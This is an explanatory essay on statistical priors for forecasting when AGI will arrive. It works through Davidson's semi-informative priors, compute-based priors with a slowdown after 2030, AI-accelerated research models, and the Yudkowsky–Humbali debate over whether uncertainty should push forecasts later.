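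Davidson uses two other reference classes to set upper limits on f. For the first, he supposes that scientific fields in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies. If each had a high f, the method would predict too many of them. Expecting fewer than half a technology per decade keeps f below 1/100, and expecting fewer than a quarter keeps it below 1/300, his central value. He has very little confidence in these numbers. The second class is developments that transformed work and society. If there have been two in history, and the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress, f should be below 1/130, because AGI is less likely than a transformative development of any kind.

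The last class is notable mathematical conjectures. The research group AI Impacts found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year. Davidson thinks this class has the best data but is the least informative, because proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI.

From these four classes he derives a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300. He thinks values below 1/3000 or above 1/50 would be difficult to justify. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and accepts that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the method, mistakenly gives his best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, which is his forecast for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would have produced a forecast of 15%.

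### Updating the weights on several rules

A forecaster who can't settle on one value of f can use a hyperprior, a set of weights over several candidate priors. The weights change as each candidate's predictions succeed or fail. For example, a forecaster might start in 1956 with equal weight on f = 1/100 and f = 1/1000, both with v = 1. The 64 failures to the end of 2020 had a probability of 99/163, or 61%, under the first candidate and 999/1063, or 94%, under the second. Multiplying each probability by its starting weight of one half and rescaling to sum to one gives new weights of 39% on f = 1/100 and 61% on f = 1/1000.

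The forecast for 2036 is then 0.39 × 8.9% + 0.61 × 1.5%, or 4.4%. With the original equal weights it would have been 5.2%. The correction is small because 64 failures were not very improbable under either candidate. The correction is larger with a third candidate at f = 1/10. It lowers that candidate's weight from a third to 7%, and the forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%.

Davidson uses the example of a red button to explain why the weights have to change. The button either makes a popping sound on half of all presses or never makes one, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance of ever hearing a pop therefore can't exceed 50%. But someone who never changes the weights gives every press a 25% chance of a pop, which implies a 58% chance of at least one pop in three presses. This contradicts the 50% limit, and an opponent could offer bets that exploit the difference.

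Davidson's overall estimate also uses a hyperprior, with initial weights of 30% on trials defined by calendar year, 30% on research effort, 30% on computing power and 10% on AGI being impossible. After updating on the failure to develop AGI by 2020, he gets about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Using calendar years alone gives 4% by 2036. The other two definitions give higher probabilities because Davidson expected computing power and the number of researchers to grow quickly.

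Davidson's range for 2036 runs from 1% to 18%. At the low end, he sets f to 1/1000, gives no weight to trials defined by computing power, and starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. At the high end, he combines f = 1/100 with mostly late start dates, fast growth in inputs and a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. He considers both ends quite extreme because each combines several inputs that push in the same direction. They aren't the ends of a statistical confidence interval, and he set the starting weights by intuition.

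Davidson also argues against a high first-trial probability, f, by including "impossible" among the candidates. If a forecaster starts with 20% on "impossible", the 64 failures raise that to 23% when the alternative is f = 1/300, 29% when it is 1/100, and 67% when it is 1/10. Davidson finds the increase to 67% implausibly large and takes it as a reason to prefer a lower f. But he also says the starting weights should ignore the failures, since the update will count them. Rejecting a high f because the failures would then make impossibility too likely comes close to counting them twice.

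### When AGI needs several achievements

With any single value of f, the hazard rate is highest in the first year and then falls. This is implausible for AI, which was far less likely to reach human level in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson's conjunctive model corrects this by requiring several independent achievements, such as separate breakthroughs or abilities in different kinds of work. Each achievement has its own semi-informative prior, and AGI arrives when the last one is achieved.

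Suppose AGI needs two achievements, each with f = 1/100. After ten years, each has a 9% chance of being complete, so the chance that both are is 0.8%. A model with a single achievement and f = 1/300 gives 3.2% over the same period. After a century both models give about 25%, so the conjunctive model moves probability from early years to later ones but barely changes the total for the century.

| Year of effort | Hazard rate with one achievement, f = 1/300 | Hazard rate with two achievements, f = 1/100 each |
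|---|---|---|
| 1 (1957) | 0.33% | 0.01% |
| 10 (1966) | 0.32% | 0.15% |
| 30 (1986) | 0.30% | 0.29% |
| 65 (2021) | 0.27% | 0.35% |

As of the end of 2020, the two-achievement model gives a 5.4% chance of arrival by 2036, compared with 4.2% for one achievement. Davidson gets 6.9% with a hundred achievements and the same chance over the first century. In his sequential model, each step can begin only after the previous one is complete, so the hazard stays low for longer. In his simulations with ten steps, it overtakes the simple model's hazard after about fifty years.

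Adding requirements raises the forecast because Davidson holds the chance of success in the first century fixed, so any probability removed from the early years moves to later ones. Someone who thinks that needing many achievements makes AGI harder overall should also lower the chance for the century. The models also don't account for how many achievements are still missing, so they allow for the possibility that only one is left.

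Knowing that several achievements remain would greatly lower the probability. If one achievement with f = 1/2 is still missing after 64 years, the chance of completing it by 2036 is 20%, but if three independent ones are missing, the chance of completing all three is 0.8%. This drop depends on treating the achievements as entirely unrelated, which real research problems rarely are. Under that assumption, even if 997 out of 1,000 achievements had come easily, the forecaster would learn nothing about the last three.

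### Whether research resembles a series of trials

Critics object that AI research is not a series of independent attempts with the same chance of success each year. Researchers build on earlier results, and a new government or a war could change the pace. Davidson replies in Appendix 12 that the trials are only one way to derive the yearly probabilities. A forecaster can instead adopt the beta-geometric distribution directly, as a statement of belief about the arrival date. The method then fails only if another reasonable distribution, based on the same beliefs about difficulty, gives a very different forecast. He expects the difference to be less than a factor of two, though he admits that his argument isn't conclusive.

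As part of his evidence, he compares his prior with others that decline more slowly. A constant hazard of 1/300 a year gives a 5.2% chance of arrival by 2036, against 4.2% in his central case. He reports 5.3% for a flat prior that gives every year a probability of 1/300, and 16% for a flat prior at 1/100. He presents the two flat-prior figures as forecasts updated on the failures up to 2020, but they are sixteen times the yearly probability, without the rescaling that 64 years without success require. With rescaling, the flat prior at 1/300 gives 16/236, or 6.8%, which is within a factor of two of his central figure. The flat prior at 1/100 gives 16/36, or 44%, which is five times his corresponding figure of 8.9%.

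The reply therefore works for the central case but not at the top of Davidson's range. He could answer that a flat prior at 1/100 a year runs out of probability in 2056, and that he designed his method for people who know of no such deadline. That does limit where the method applies. With v = 1, someone who is 90% sure of success within a century of the start must also give a 50% chance of success within the first eleven years. The same family of distributions can't express a belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070. Davidson recommends a different distribution for anyone with good reason to believe in an end date.

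### One probability for deep ignorance

One of the academics who reviewed the method before publication objected to using a single probability at all. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% chance of heads, although the forecaster knows much more about the first. The reviewer would keep a set of weighted priors and use the whole set to make decisions. A hyperprior starts with such a set, but averaging it into one forecast hides how much the priors differ.

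How a person handles disagreement between priors can change their decision. Suppose five priors have equal weight, and AGI is near according to one and far off according to the other four. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far off, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Investing is worth 0.6 on average, so a person who maximizes expected value doesn't invest. A more cautious person picks the choice that could lose the least compared with the better option. Investing could lose 1 if AGI is far off, and not investing could lose 2 if it is near, so this person invests.

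The objection is stronger as advice about decisions than as a criticism of the forecast. The reviewer accepted that, if the goal was a single number, Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other. But the forecaster still needs to keep the separate priors for later updates. If more years pass without AGI, a 4.4% forecast from the two-rule mixture above will shift toward the slower rule, while a 4.4% forecast from a constant hazard the forecaster feels sure of won't change.

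### How much rests on the first-trial probability

Within Davidson's preferred ranges, lowering v from 1 to 0.5 reduces the forecast probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6% in the central case. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises it to 4.8%. Raising f from 1/1000 to 1/100 multiplies the forecast by six. When f is very low, halving it roughly halves the forecast.

The record of failure can't settle the choice of f. It is strong evidence against Laplace's rule, since 70 straight failures were more than 50 times as likely under f = 1/300. But it favours f = 1/1000 over f = 1/100 by only about 1.6 to 1, and it would favour one in a million over both. Until the milestone arrives, every additional failure supports a lower f, so the lower limit has to be based on something else. Davidson bases it on the success of other research fields. He suggested testing the method on technologies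 that people in 1920 expected to be important, but left that for future work.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because there is no clear first trial, and so no sensible probability to assign to it. This is a fair complaint about the name "first-trial probability", but nobody has to judge the first year in isolation. Davidson's central value for that probability, f, corresponds to a 25% chance of success in the first century, which is easier to think about and dispute.

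Put that way, though, the formula adds little to the judgement. Spreading 25% evenly over a century gives 4% for any sixteen years and 2.5% for any ten. The central case gives almost exactly the same probabilities of AGI by 2036, starting from 2020 and 2026 respectively. The formula is more useful for showing which disagreements matter. For example, it shows that decades of failure can't justify a forecast near 1% unless the forecaster expected from the beginning that AGI would take many centuries.

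Davidson estimated what was reasonable to believe at the end of 2020 while deliberately leaving out most of the evidence about AI, including what AI systems could do, how fast they were improving and when AI researchers expected AGI. At the time, he thought the capabilities of existing systems should lower the forecast for the next few years, because no system could run a company, write a novel or do scientific research. He calculated that being sure AGI wouldn't arrive by 2025 would reduce the overall chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. Anyone who judges that 2025 did end without AGI can now use 4.6% as a prior, but it still depends on his 2020 projections of spending and research growth. The evidence from AI systems also has to be reassessed, since the gap Davidson saw in 2021 is a poor guide to how far today's systems are from the milestone.

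## Counting computing power and research effort instead of years

A rule that counts calendar years treats 2027 the same as 1957, even though AI developers now do far more work each year than the field's founders could. If the uncertainty is about how much work the milestone needs, the forecaster should put the prior on that amount and then estimate how much work will be done each year.

Let C(k) be the total amount of some input by the end of year k, and let F(C) be the probability that this amount is enough to reach the milestone. The probability of arrival in year k is then

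p(k) = F(C(k)) − F(C(k−1))

Each year gets the probability that the prior assigns to the input levels reached during that year, so years of fast growth get more. This is the strongest structural argument for giving more weight to the near term, because developers are increasing their inputs very quickly and may not be able to keep doing so.

Forecasters most often use training compute as the input, meaning the number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. Plausible estimates of the compute needed for a milestone differ by factors of thousands or more, so forecasters count in tenfold increases. The simplest prior is log-uniform, which gives each tenfold increase within a chosen range the same probability.

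### A worked case with a slowdown

Suppose the milestone needs somewhere between one and a trillion times the compute of today's largest training run. That range contains twelve tenfold increases, and an even spread gives each a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. A year in which the largest run grows by a factor of g covers log₁₀(g) tenfold increases, so

p = log₁₀(g) / 12

*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, puts recent growth in AI compute at 3x to 5x a year and suggests it will fall to about 1.5x around the end of the decade. On a log scale, growth of 5x in a year covers 0.70 of a tenfold increase and gives that year a probability of 5.8%. Growth of 1.5x covers 0.18 and gives 1.5%.

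If growth stays at 5x through 2030 and then drops to 1.5x, the years 2027 to 2030 together get 23% of the probability, and each later year gets 1.5%. A constant hazard rate also gives more weight to earlier years, but here the hazard rate itself falls, from 7.1% in 2030 to 1.9% in 2031.

| Last year of 5x growth | Arrival by end of 2030 | Arrival by end of 2036 | Median year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 23% | 2055 |
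| 2030 | 23% | 32% | 2049 |
| 2032 | 23% | 41% | 2043 |
| No slowdown | 23% | 58% | 2035 |

Each two-year delay in the slowdown brings the median forward by six years. A forecaster who is unsure when the slowdown will come should average the cases. With equal weight on the three slowdown dates, the yearly probability falls in three steps instead of one, from 5.8% through 2028 to 4.4% in 2029 and 2030, 2.9% in 2031 and 2032, and 1.5% after that.

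The width of the prior matters even more for the median. With a slowdown after 2030, a prior covering six tenfold increases has its median in 2032, and one covering 24 has its median in 2083. But width doesn't change how probable one year is relative to another. Under all three priors, a year of 5x growth is about four times as likely to contain the milestone as a year of 1.5x growth, because log 5 is about four times log 1.5. To cancel the extra weight on near-term years, a forecaster would have to believe that a tenfold increase after the slowdown is four times as likely to produce the milestone as one before it. A forecaster who is confident that the milestone is many tenfold increases away could believe this.

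Slow growth in compute can also mean that the milestone is never reached. If compute stopped growing at the end of 2050, the worked case would put only 53% of its probability on amounts of compute reached by then, and the other 47% on amounts that are never reached.

The prior's starting point can be criticised for the same reason as the start dates in Laplace's rule. According to 80,000 Hours, training compute has grown more than fourfold a year since the deep learning era began. A forecaster who placed this twelve-step prior on compute in 2012, and expected 4x annual growth, would have given the milestone a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it hasn't arrived by then, fewer than four of the twelve tenfold increases remain, and the forecaster should give 2027 about 20%, assuming 5x growth. Restarting the prior from today's compute would give 2027 a 5.8% chance instead. Restarting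 is reasonable if the forecaster has learned from the record that the old upper limit was too low, but it is a new judgement about the range, and the forecaster should not repeat it every time the milestone fails to appear.

### Davidson's trials in research effort and compute

Davidson applied the same idea by changing what his update rule counts as a trial. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020, was 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with research effort and 15% with training compute.

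In the research version, a trial is a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI. Davidson chose percentages because he didn't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required. A thousand more researcher-years would double the total in a field that had a thousand, but would add only 1% in a field that had 100,000. Treating each researcher-year as one trial would give both increases equal weight, which would imply that the forecaster already knew roughly how much research AGI needs.

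Davidson supports this choice with a model from the economist Charles Jones. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, A improves at a rate proportional to L × A^φ, where φ measures how past progress affects new research. When φ is below 1, A is proportional to total researcher-years raised to the power 1/(1−φ). Each 1% increase in total researcher-years therefore improves the technology by the same percentage, however advanced it already is. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, though he acknowledges that one could attach that chance to absolute improvements instead.

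If the number of researchers grows at a steady percentage, every year contains the same number of trials, and the method is equivalent to counting years. The forecast rises only if AI research grows faster than research usually does. The American research workforce grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson put growth in AI at 11%, based mainly on the number of published papers. Each calendar year of AI research then counts as about two and a half typical years. The 64 years of failure up to 2020 count as 159 typical years, and the sixteen years to 2036 count as 40. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 per typical year, the chance of success by 2036 is 40/498, or 8%.

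Faster growth adds past failures as well as future attempts, which is why two and a half times as many trials only doubled the forecast. The forecast also depends on the growth rate assumed to be typical of fields like AI. If that rate is 8.6%, the forecast falls from 8% to 5.1%.

### Why compute gave the highest figure

For compute, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop one system. To compare this with research, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis, which found that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a fixed score on an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half doublings. The total researcher-years spent on AI had roughly doubled over that period, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute.

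At that exchange rate, each doubling of compute counts as about 3.3 typical years of research. Compute doubled nearly 59 times between a one-dollar computation in 1956 and the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, so the failures count as about 193 typical years. If the largest training run of 2036 cost $100 million, the sixteen years from 2020 would count as 37 typical years, and the forecast would be 7%. A $100 billion run would raise it to 13%.

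The other approaches used quantities from biology. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Davidson, had estimated that 10^15 operations a second would match the brain. At that speed, thirty years of human life amount to about 10^24 operations, and two weeks to about 10^21. Another colleague, Ajeya Cotra, estimated that repeating the whole of evolution would take 10^41 operations. That estimate comes from her 2020 draft, now usually called the biological anchors report, in which she used such quantities to spread probability over amounts of training compute. She then converted the result into dates by projecting spending, the price of compute and the efficiency of algorithms.

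Davidson built three simpler priors from these quantities, and weighted them equally with the estimate based on research.

| How the compute prior was set | Failures count from | AGI by 2036, $100 million run | AGI by 2036, $100 billion run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with research effort | 1956 | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance of AGI by 10^24 operations | 1956 | 8.9% | 16% |
| Even chance by 10^41, none before 10^21 | Compute passing 10^21 | 13% | 22% |
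| Log-uniform from 10^21 to 10^41 | Compute passing 10^21 | 15% | 29% |

The average is about 15%, but half the weight is on priors that ignore failures before compute reached 10^21, which developers had passed only recently. The 4% and 8% figures both count failures from 1956. The first two rows alone would give a compute estimate of about 11%, so more than half of the gap between 8% and 15% depends on the priors that start counting later.

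The worked case derives directly from the log-uniform row. That row assigns a 5% probability to each of twenty tenfold increases in computing power, or 4% after setting aside a 20% chance that AGI needs more computing power than evolution did. GPT-3 had already ruled out about 2.7 of these increases. A $100 million run in 2036 would cover another 3.3, which gives a 13% probability of AGI, or 15% after rescaling to account for the increases already ruled out.

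Later events have undercut some of these inputs. Figures from 80,000 Hours imply that GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twenty times the human-lifetime anchor, the level at which the second prior gave AGI an even chance. The organisation also projects a run of about 2 × 10^28 operations by around 2028, at a cost of about $6 billion. That would be sixty times the figure in Davidson's cheaper scenario for 2036, reached eight years earlier. As of 2020, his log-uniform prior gave a 22% chance that growth from GPT-3 to a run of that size would produce AGI. If it doesn't, each remaining tenfold increase will have about a 5.6% chance of doing so.

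### Why compute growth may slow around 2030

The near-term peak exists only if growth slows. 80,000 Hours expects the current trend to last until at least 2028 and then run into several limits.

Money is the most flexible of these constraints. Companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that, in 2028, could train a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4. Another hundredfold increase would require trillions, comparable to the investment in railways during the industrial revolution. AI companies could pay for that if their revenue reached trillions of dollars, which 80,000 Hours thinks could take one to three years on current trends.

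Chip production is harder to expand. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes all the leading AI chips, and until recently it used most of its advanced capacity for mobile phones. AI chip production could grow much faster than total chip production by taking over that capacity. AI chips now use about half of TSMC's advanced capacity, so after one more doubling their growth will depend on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML, even at maximum output, may support only 20% annual growth in the number of chips from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total compute grows about 1.56x a year (1.2 × 1.3), which is the basis for the 1.5x in the worked case.

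Electricity is a further constraint. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold expansion would raise that to 40%. That would require building many power stations, which regulation or a shortage of skilled workers could hinder.

Companies may overcome these limits if AI becomes valuable enough. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only about $150 billion over the past five years, and trillions in AI revenue could pay for much more. But factories and power stations take years to build, so some slowdown is more likely than none. 80,000 Hours reports that many forecasters expect a slowdown, including the AI Futures Project, which projects a gradual decline in growth.

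In its own forecast, 80,000 Hours gives a 40% chance to transformative AI in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that still arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else, and says these numbers can easily move by 25 points. If the first period ends in 2029, the yearly probability is about 13% through 2029 and 5% from 2030 to 2035. The hazard rate drops from 18% in 2029 to 8% in 2030, then climbs to 14% by 2035. The peak is milder than in the worked case, where probability falls by a factor of four.

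### Whether algorithms slow down too

Progress also depends on algorithms, which is one reason to expect a milder peak. 80,000 Hours estimates that better algorithms make each unit of compute about three times as effective every year. Multiplying this by the growth in physical compute gives the growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute needed to match today's training run using older algorithms. A prior on effective compute produces a much smaller drop if algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

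| Yearly growth | Effective compute | Probability per year at 1/12 per tenfold increase | Time needed for two years of present progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5x, algorithms 3x | 15x | 9.8% | 2 years |
| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 3x | 4.5x | 5.4% | 3.6 years |
| Compute 1.5x, algorithms 1.5x | 2.25x | 2.9% | 6.7 years |

If algorithmic progress is unaffected, a year before the slowdown is only 1.8 times as probable as a year after it. If algorithmic progress also falls to 1.5x, the ratio is 3.3. The last column is close to 80,000 Hours' estimates that two years of progress at the present rate would take three to five years if compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce slowed too.

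The two will probably slow together. Researchers need compute for experiments, and each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires an ever larger workforce. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can multiply its staff by ten every four years for long. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the number of researchers to slow in the early 2030s, unless AI can do their work by then.

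### When a missing idea sets the date

A harder objection is that the milestone may depend on something that more computing power and research effort won't provide. Current systems do best on tasks whose answers a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and coding, because developers can reward correct answers in training. Much professional work has vague goals and takes months to judge. 80,000 Hours considers this difference the strongest case against rapid progress, since AI could become superhuman at well-defined tasks and still remain a tool. Some sceptics think AI will need either a breakthrough in learning continuously from small amounts of experience or years of data from real workplaces.

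Suppose the milestone requires both enough compute and one missing idea. The compute part follows the worked case, with a slowdown after 2030, and the idea has a constant hazard of 10% a year. That rate roughly fits 80,000 Hours' observation that advances as basic as deep learning or the transformer, the design behind current language models, come about once a decade. The chance that both are in place by a given year is the product of the two separate chances. The probability of first reaching the milestone in a given year is then 0.6% for 2027, 1.6% for 2028, 2.5% for 2029 and 3.3% for 2030, followed by about 2.1% a year from 2031 to 2036.

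The probability still peaks in 2030, but the early 2030s are now more probable than 2027 or 2028. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 falls from 32% to 21%. So a forecaster who accepts everything about chips and power can still reject extra weight on the next two years if they think one idea is probably missing.

This calculation treats the idea's arrival as independent of compute, which is too pessimistic about the near term. When one source of progress begins to run out, researchers look for another, and more compute lets them test more candidates. Smaller innovations, such as training models to reason, have appeared every one or two years during the rapid expansion. If the yearly chance of finding the idea also falls when growth slows, the prior regains some of its extra weight on the near term. The evidence is weak on both sides, because a pattern of one basic advance per decade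 rests on very few cases.

Political limits work differently from physical ones. If governments stopped larger training runs for two years, compute growth would add little or no probability of reaching the milestone in those years. Once growth resumed, each year would receive the share of the prior originally assigned to the year two years before it. A pause therefore moves probability to later dates, while a permanent drop in growth spreads it thinly over many decades.

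### AI that speeds up AI research

The slowdown argument depends on people remaining the main source of research. AI systems that do research could replace the missing growth in the workforce, and might then produce better AI researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, it will likely become clear between 2028 and 2032 whether this feedback outpaces the physical limits. The hazard rate rises if it does and falls if it doesn't.

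80,000 Hours argues that strong feedback could fit three to five years of progress, at the present rate, into less than one. In the worked case, such a year would have 17% to 29% of the original probability, against 1.5% for an ordinary year after the slowdown. A 20% chance that a given year after 2030 contains four years' progress would raise that year's overall probability from 1.5% to 5.8%, the same as for a year before the slowdown.

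*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies how uncertain the timing of this feedback would be. In its model, improvements arrive at random, and each multiplies AI capability by some factor. The rate of arrival depends on capability raised to a power, ε, which equals the returns to extra research labour minus the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. If ε is positive, improvements come faster and faster until capability becomes infinite at a finite date. No real system can do that, so the model breaks down at that date.

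If ε is 0.39, a value from a Cambridge working paper, and the first doubling is expected to take 4.5 months, each doubling takes on average 76% as long as the one before. If each improvement doubles capability, the expected time until the breakdown is 19 months. The spread around that time depends on how large the improvements are.

| Size of each improvement | Mean time | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance within 12 months |
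|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Li and colleagues say that all these numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. The model also counts years from the point when AI does all of the research, and it doesn't estimate when that will happen. It is still a clear example of a rising hazard rate. For improvements that double capability, the formula gives a hazard of 14% in the first year, about 76% in the second and about 89% in the third.

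Uncertainty about ε removes most of that certainty. The working paper's range for the returns to research includes values at which the feedback fades. Li and colleagues turned that range into an illustrative prior, which gives a 74% chance that ε is positive. Among those cases, the median wait was 17 months, but 15% took more than five years and 7.4% more than ten. For long waits, the survival probability falls as one over the time elapsed, as it does under the repaired version of Laplace's rule, so the mean wait is infinite. Each year without the breakdown is evidence that ε is small or negative, so a forecaster who starts by expecting a rising hazard may end up with a falling one.

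If every improvement takes a fixed time to reach the AI systems that do the research, capability in the model never becomes infinite, however short the delay. The delay postpones a milestone but doesn't rule it out, because a milestone requires only finite capability and growth is still extremely fast. With a three-month delay, for example, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every six months.

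It is hard to measure whether this feedback has begun. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by August 2026 its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. They caution that running time is not the same as useful research, that OpenAI's compute was growing over the same period, and that people still directed the work. 80,000 Hours reports an AI Futures Project estimate that AI tools have roughly doubled the productivity of programmers at AI companies. Research speeds up by less than that, because researchers also have to choose experiments and wait for results.

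The effect on the prior depends on when the feedback would start. The AI Futures Project expects an AI that fully automates coding between about 2027 and 2030, and AI that outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task one to three years later. If that is right, the feedback would add probability mostly between 2028 and 2033, raising the near-term peak for a milestone such as doing any remote job. If automated research arrives only in the 2040s, the feedback would create a second peak in that decade.

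## Whether uncertainty should push the expected date later

A forecaster who accepts the slowdown argument, and so expects the probability to peak before 2030, may still suspect that the argument is mistaken. Many people think humility requires spreading the probability over more years. Because the milestone can't arrive in the past, this mostly adds later years. For example, if a forecaster replaces 10% on each year from 2027 to 2036 with 5% on each year from 2027 to 2046, the median moves from 2031 to 2036.

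Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the inference that uncertainty should push the expected date later. The piece mainly criticizes Cotra's biological anchors report, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's post *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky expected it to arrive sooner.

### Humbali's argument

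Humbali, the character who appeals to humility, argues that because Yudkowsky expects AGI before 2050, Yudkowsky must put more probability on each year before then than Cotra does. Humbali says this gives Yudkowsky's distribution lower entropy, meaning that it spreads probability less evenly. He thinks anyone who might be wrong should move toward higher entropy, so he concludes that Yudkowsky should move toward Cotra's later forecast.

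Yudkowsky replies by applying the same rule to a much later forecast. Humans have gone at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so an ignorance prior such as Gott's formula gives a median wait of another 50,000 years. This forecast has far higher entropy than Cotra's, so it is humbler by Humbali's rule. But Yudkowsky points out that it also implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years (Gott's formula gives 98%). Humbali admits that he would call such a claim overconfident.

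In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Humbali then falls back on a median about 30 years away, with the probability spread over the next century. He calls this about as uncertain as anyone can be, because a wider forecast implies that AGI probably won't arrive within 30 years and a narrower one implies that it probably will. But one could use the same reasoning to defend a median of 10 years or 300. Humbali treats his own forecast as the base rate that everyone else should return to. Yudkowsky also cites Charles Platt's rule of thumb that AI forecasters always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 median of about 2050 fits this rule. A 30-year forecast may therefore seem modest mainly because people are used to hearing it.

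Yudkowsky accepts some reasons for choosing a later date, and moves his own expectations slightly later because events have tended to take longer than he guessed. Unlike Humbali's argument, which relies only on the possibility of error, this correction relies on past errors in a known direction. Yudkowsky also thought Cotra's date was too late because he expected researchers to find methods that needed less compute than the ones in her estimate.

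Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's forecast was too late, and later events support that conclusion better than his reasons for it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that a date centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that most current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. But it also finds that Cotra's disputed assumptions mostly held up. Yudkowsky had suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level.

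### What maximum entropy requires

For a prior over years, entropy is

H = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + p(2) log₂ p(2) + …]

A uniform prior over n years has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so doubling the range adds one bit. It also doubles the median wait. For example, a uniform prior over 32 years has 5 bits of entropy and a median in year 16, while one over 64 years has 6 bits and a median in year 32. If the future has no last year, entropy has no maximum, because a longer range can always raise it.

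Under the principle of maximum entropy, a forecaster chooses the most evenly spread distribution that satisfies the known constraints. With enough constraints, this gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on constraints such as the mean wait, which the forecaster has to choose on other grounds. A mean wait of 20 years gives a constant hazard of 5% a year and a median in year 14, while a mean of 40 years gives a hazard of 2.5% and a median in year 28.

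The answer also depends on the units. Each row of this table gives the maximum-entropy prior for one choice of range and one choice of what to treat as equally likely.

| What gets equal probability | Range | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | 2027 to 2126 | 2076 |
| Each year | 2027 to 2226 | 2126 |
| Equal ratios of waiting time (weights 1/k) | 1 to 100 years | 2034 |
| Each tenfold increase in compute, with a slowdown after 2030 | 12 tenfold increases | 2049 |

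Several readers of the dialogue made this point about units. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Gurkenglas asked why anyone should measure entropy over single years instead of over ranges such as 2023–2024, 2025–2099, 2100–3000 and everything after 3000. Giving those four ranges equal probability would put a quarter of the total on 2023–2024. TekhneMakre added that each way of dividing up the possibilities has its own uniform distribution, so the division already contains the forecaster's assumptions. Forecasters can use entropy to compare two forecasts only after they choose a division, and dividing by year already assumes that distant years deserve as much weight as near ones.

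### Widening a forecast without moving its median

Even with single years as the unit, a wider distribution doesn't necessarily have a later median. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster's median wait is 24 years, which puts the median date in 2050, and the forecaster uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of waiting time. The table shows wider versions of that curve with the same median.

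| 80% interval for the wait | Arrival within 5 years | Arrival within 10 years | Wait of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 40 years | under 0.1% | 1.5% | under 0.1% |
| 10 to 58 years | 1.2% | 10% | 2% |
| 6 to 98 years | 8% | 21% | 10% |
| 3 to 189 years | 16% | 29% | 19% |

When a forecaster who was confident in 2050 becomes less sure, probability moves from the years around 2050 to both earlier and later years. The forecaster should therefore assign more probability to the next five years. If the forecaster spreads out only the half of the distribution after the median, the next five years gain no probability, but the median still doesn't move.

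Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments that moving probability from around 2050 to the years just ahead can produce a forecast with an earlier median and higher entropy than Cotra's. As a rough check, if the probability in her published figures is spread evenly within each period, her forecast gives about 0.9% to each year from 2021 to 2031 and 1.9% to each year from 2032 to 2052. Giving all these years equal probability raises the entropy and increases the chance of arrival by 2031 from 10% to 17%, while the median stays in 2052. Moving two more percentage points from 2053–2100 to 2021–2052 brings the median forward to 2051 and still leaves the entropy slightly higher than in the original.

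The best defence of Humbali comes from a commenter called davidad, who compared growing uncertainty to heat spreading along a rod. The present is a barrier at one end, since the milestone can't arrive earlier than now. If probability keeps spreading evenly in both directions, the barrier reflects it and the median eventually moves later without limit, so the usual intuition that uncertainty pushes the date later is correct for this kind of spreading. But davidad added that this is only one way to raise entropy. A forecaster can hold the median at 2050 and keep raising entropy indefinitely by stretching the half of the distribution after that date.

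### What doubt should return to

Some commenters on the dialogue thought that the question "what if you're wrong?" should not change a forecast. Adele Lopez and Rafael Harth argued that a probability distribution already expresses its author's uncertainty, so it should change only in response to new evidence. CronoDAS added that if the question required a wider forecast, someone could ask it again about the wider one, and so on forever.

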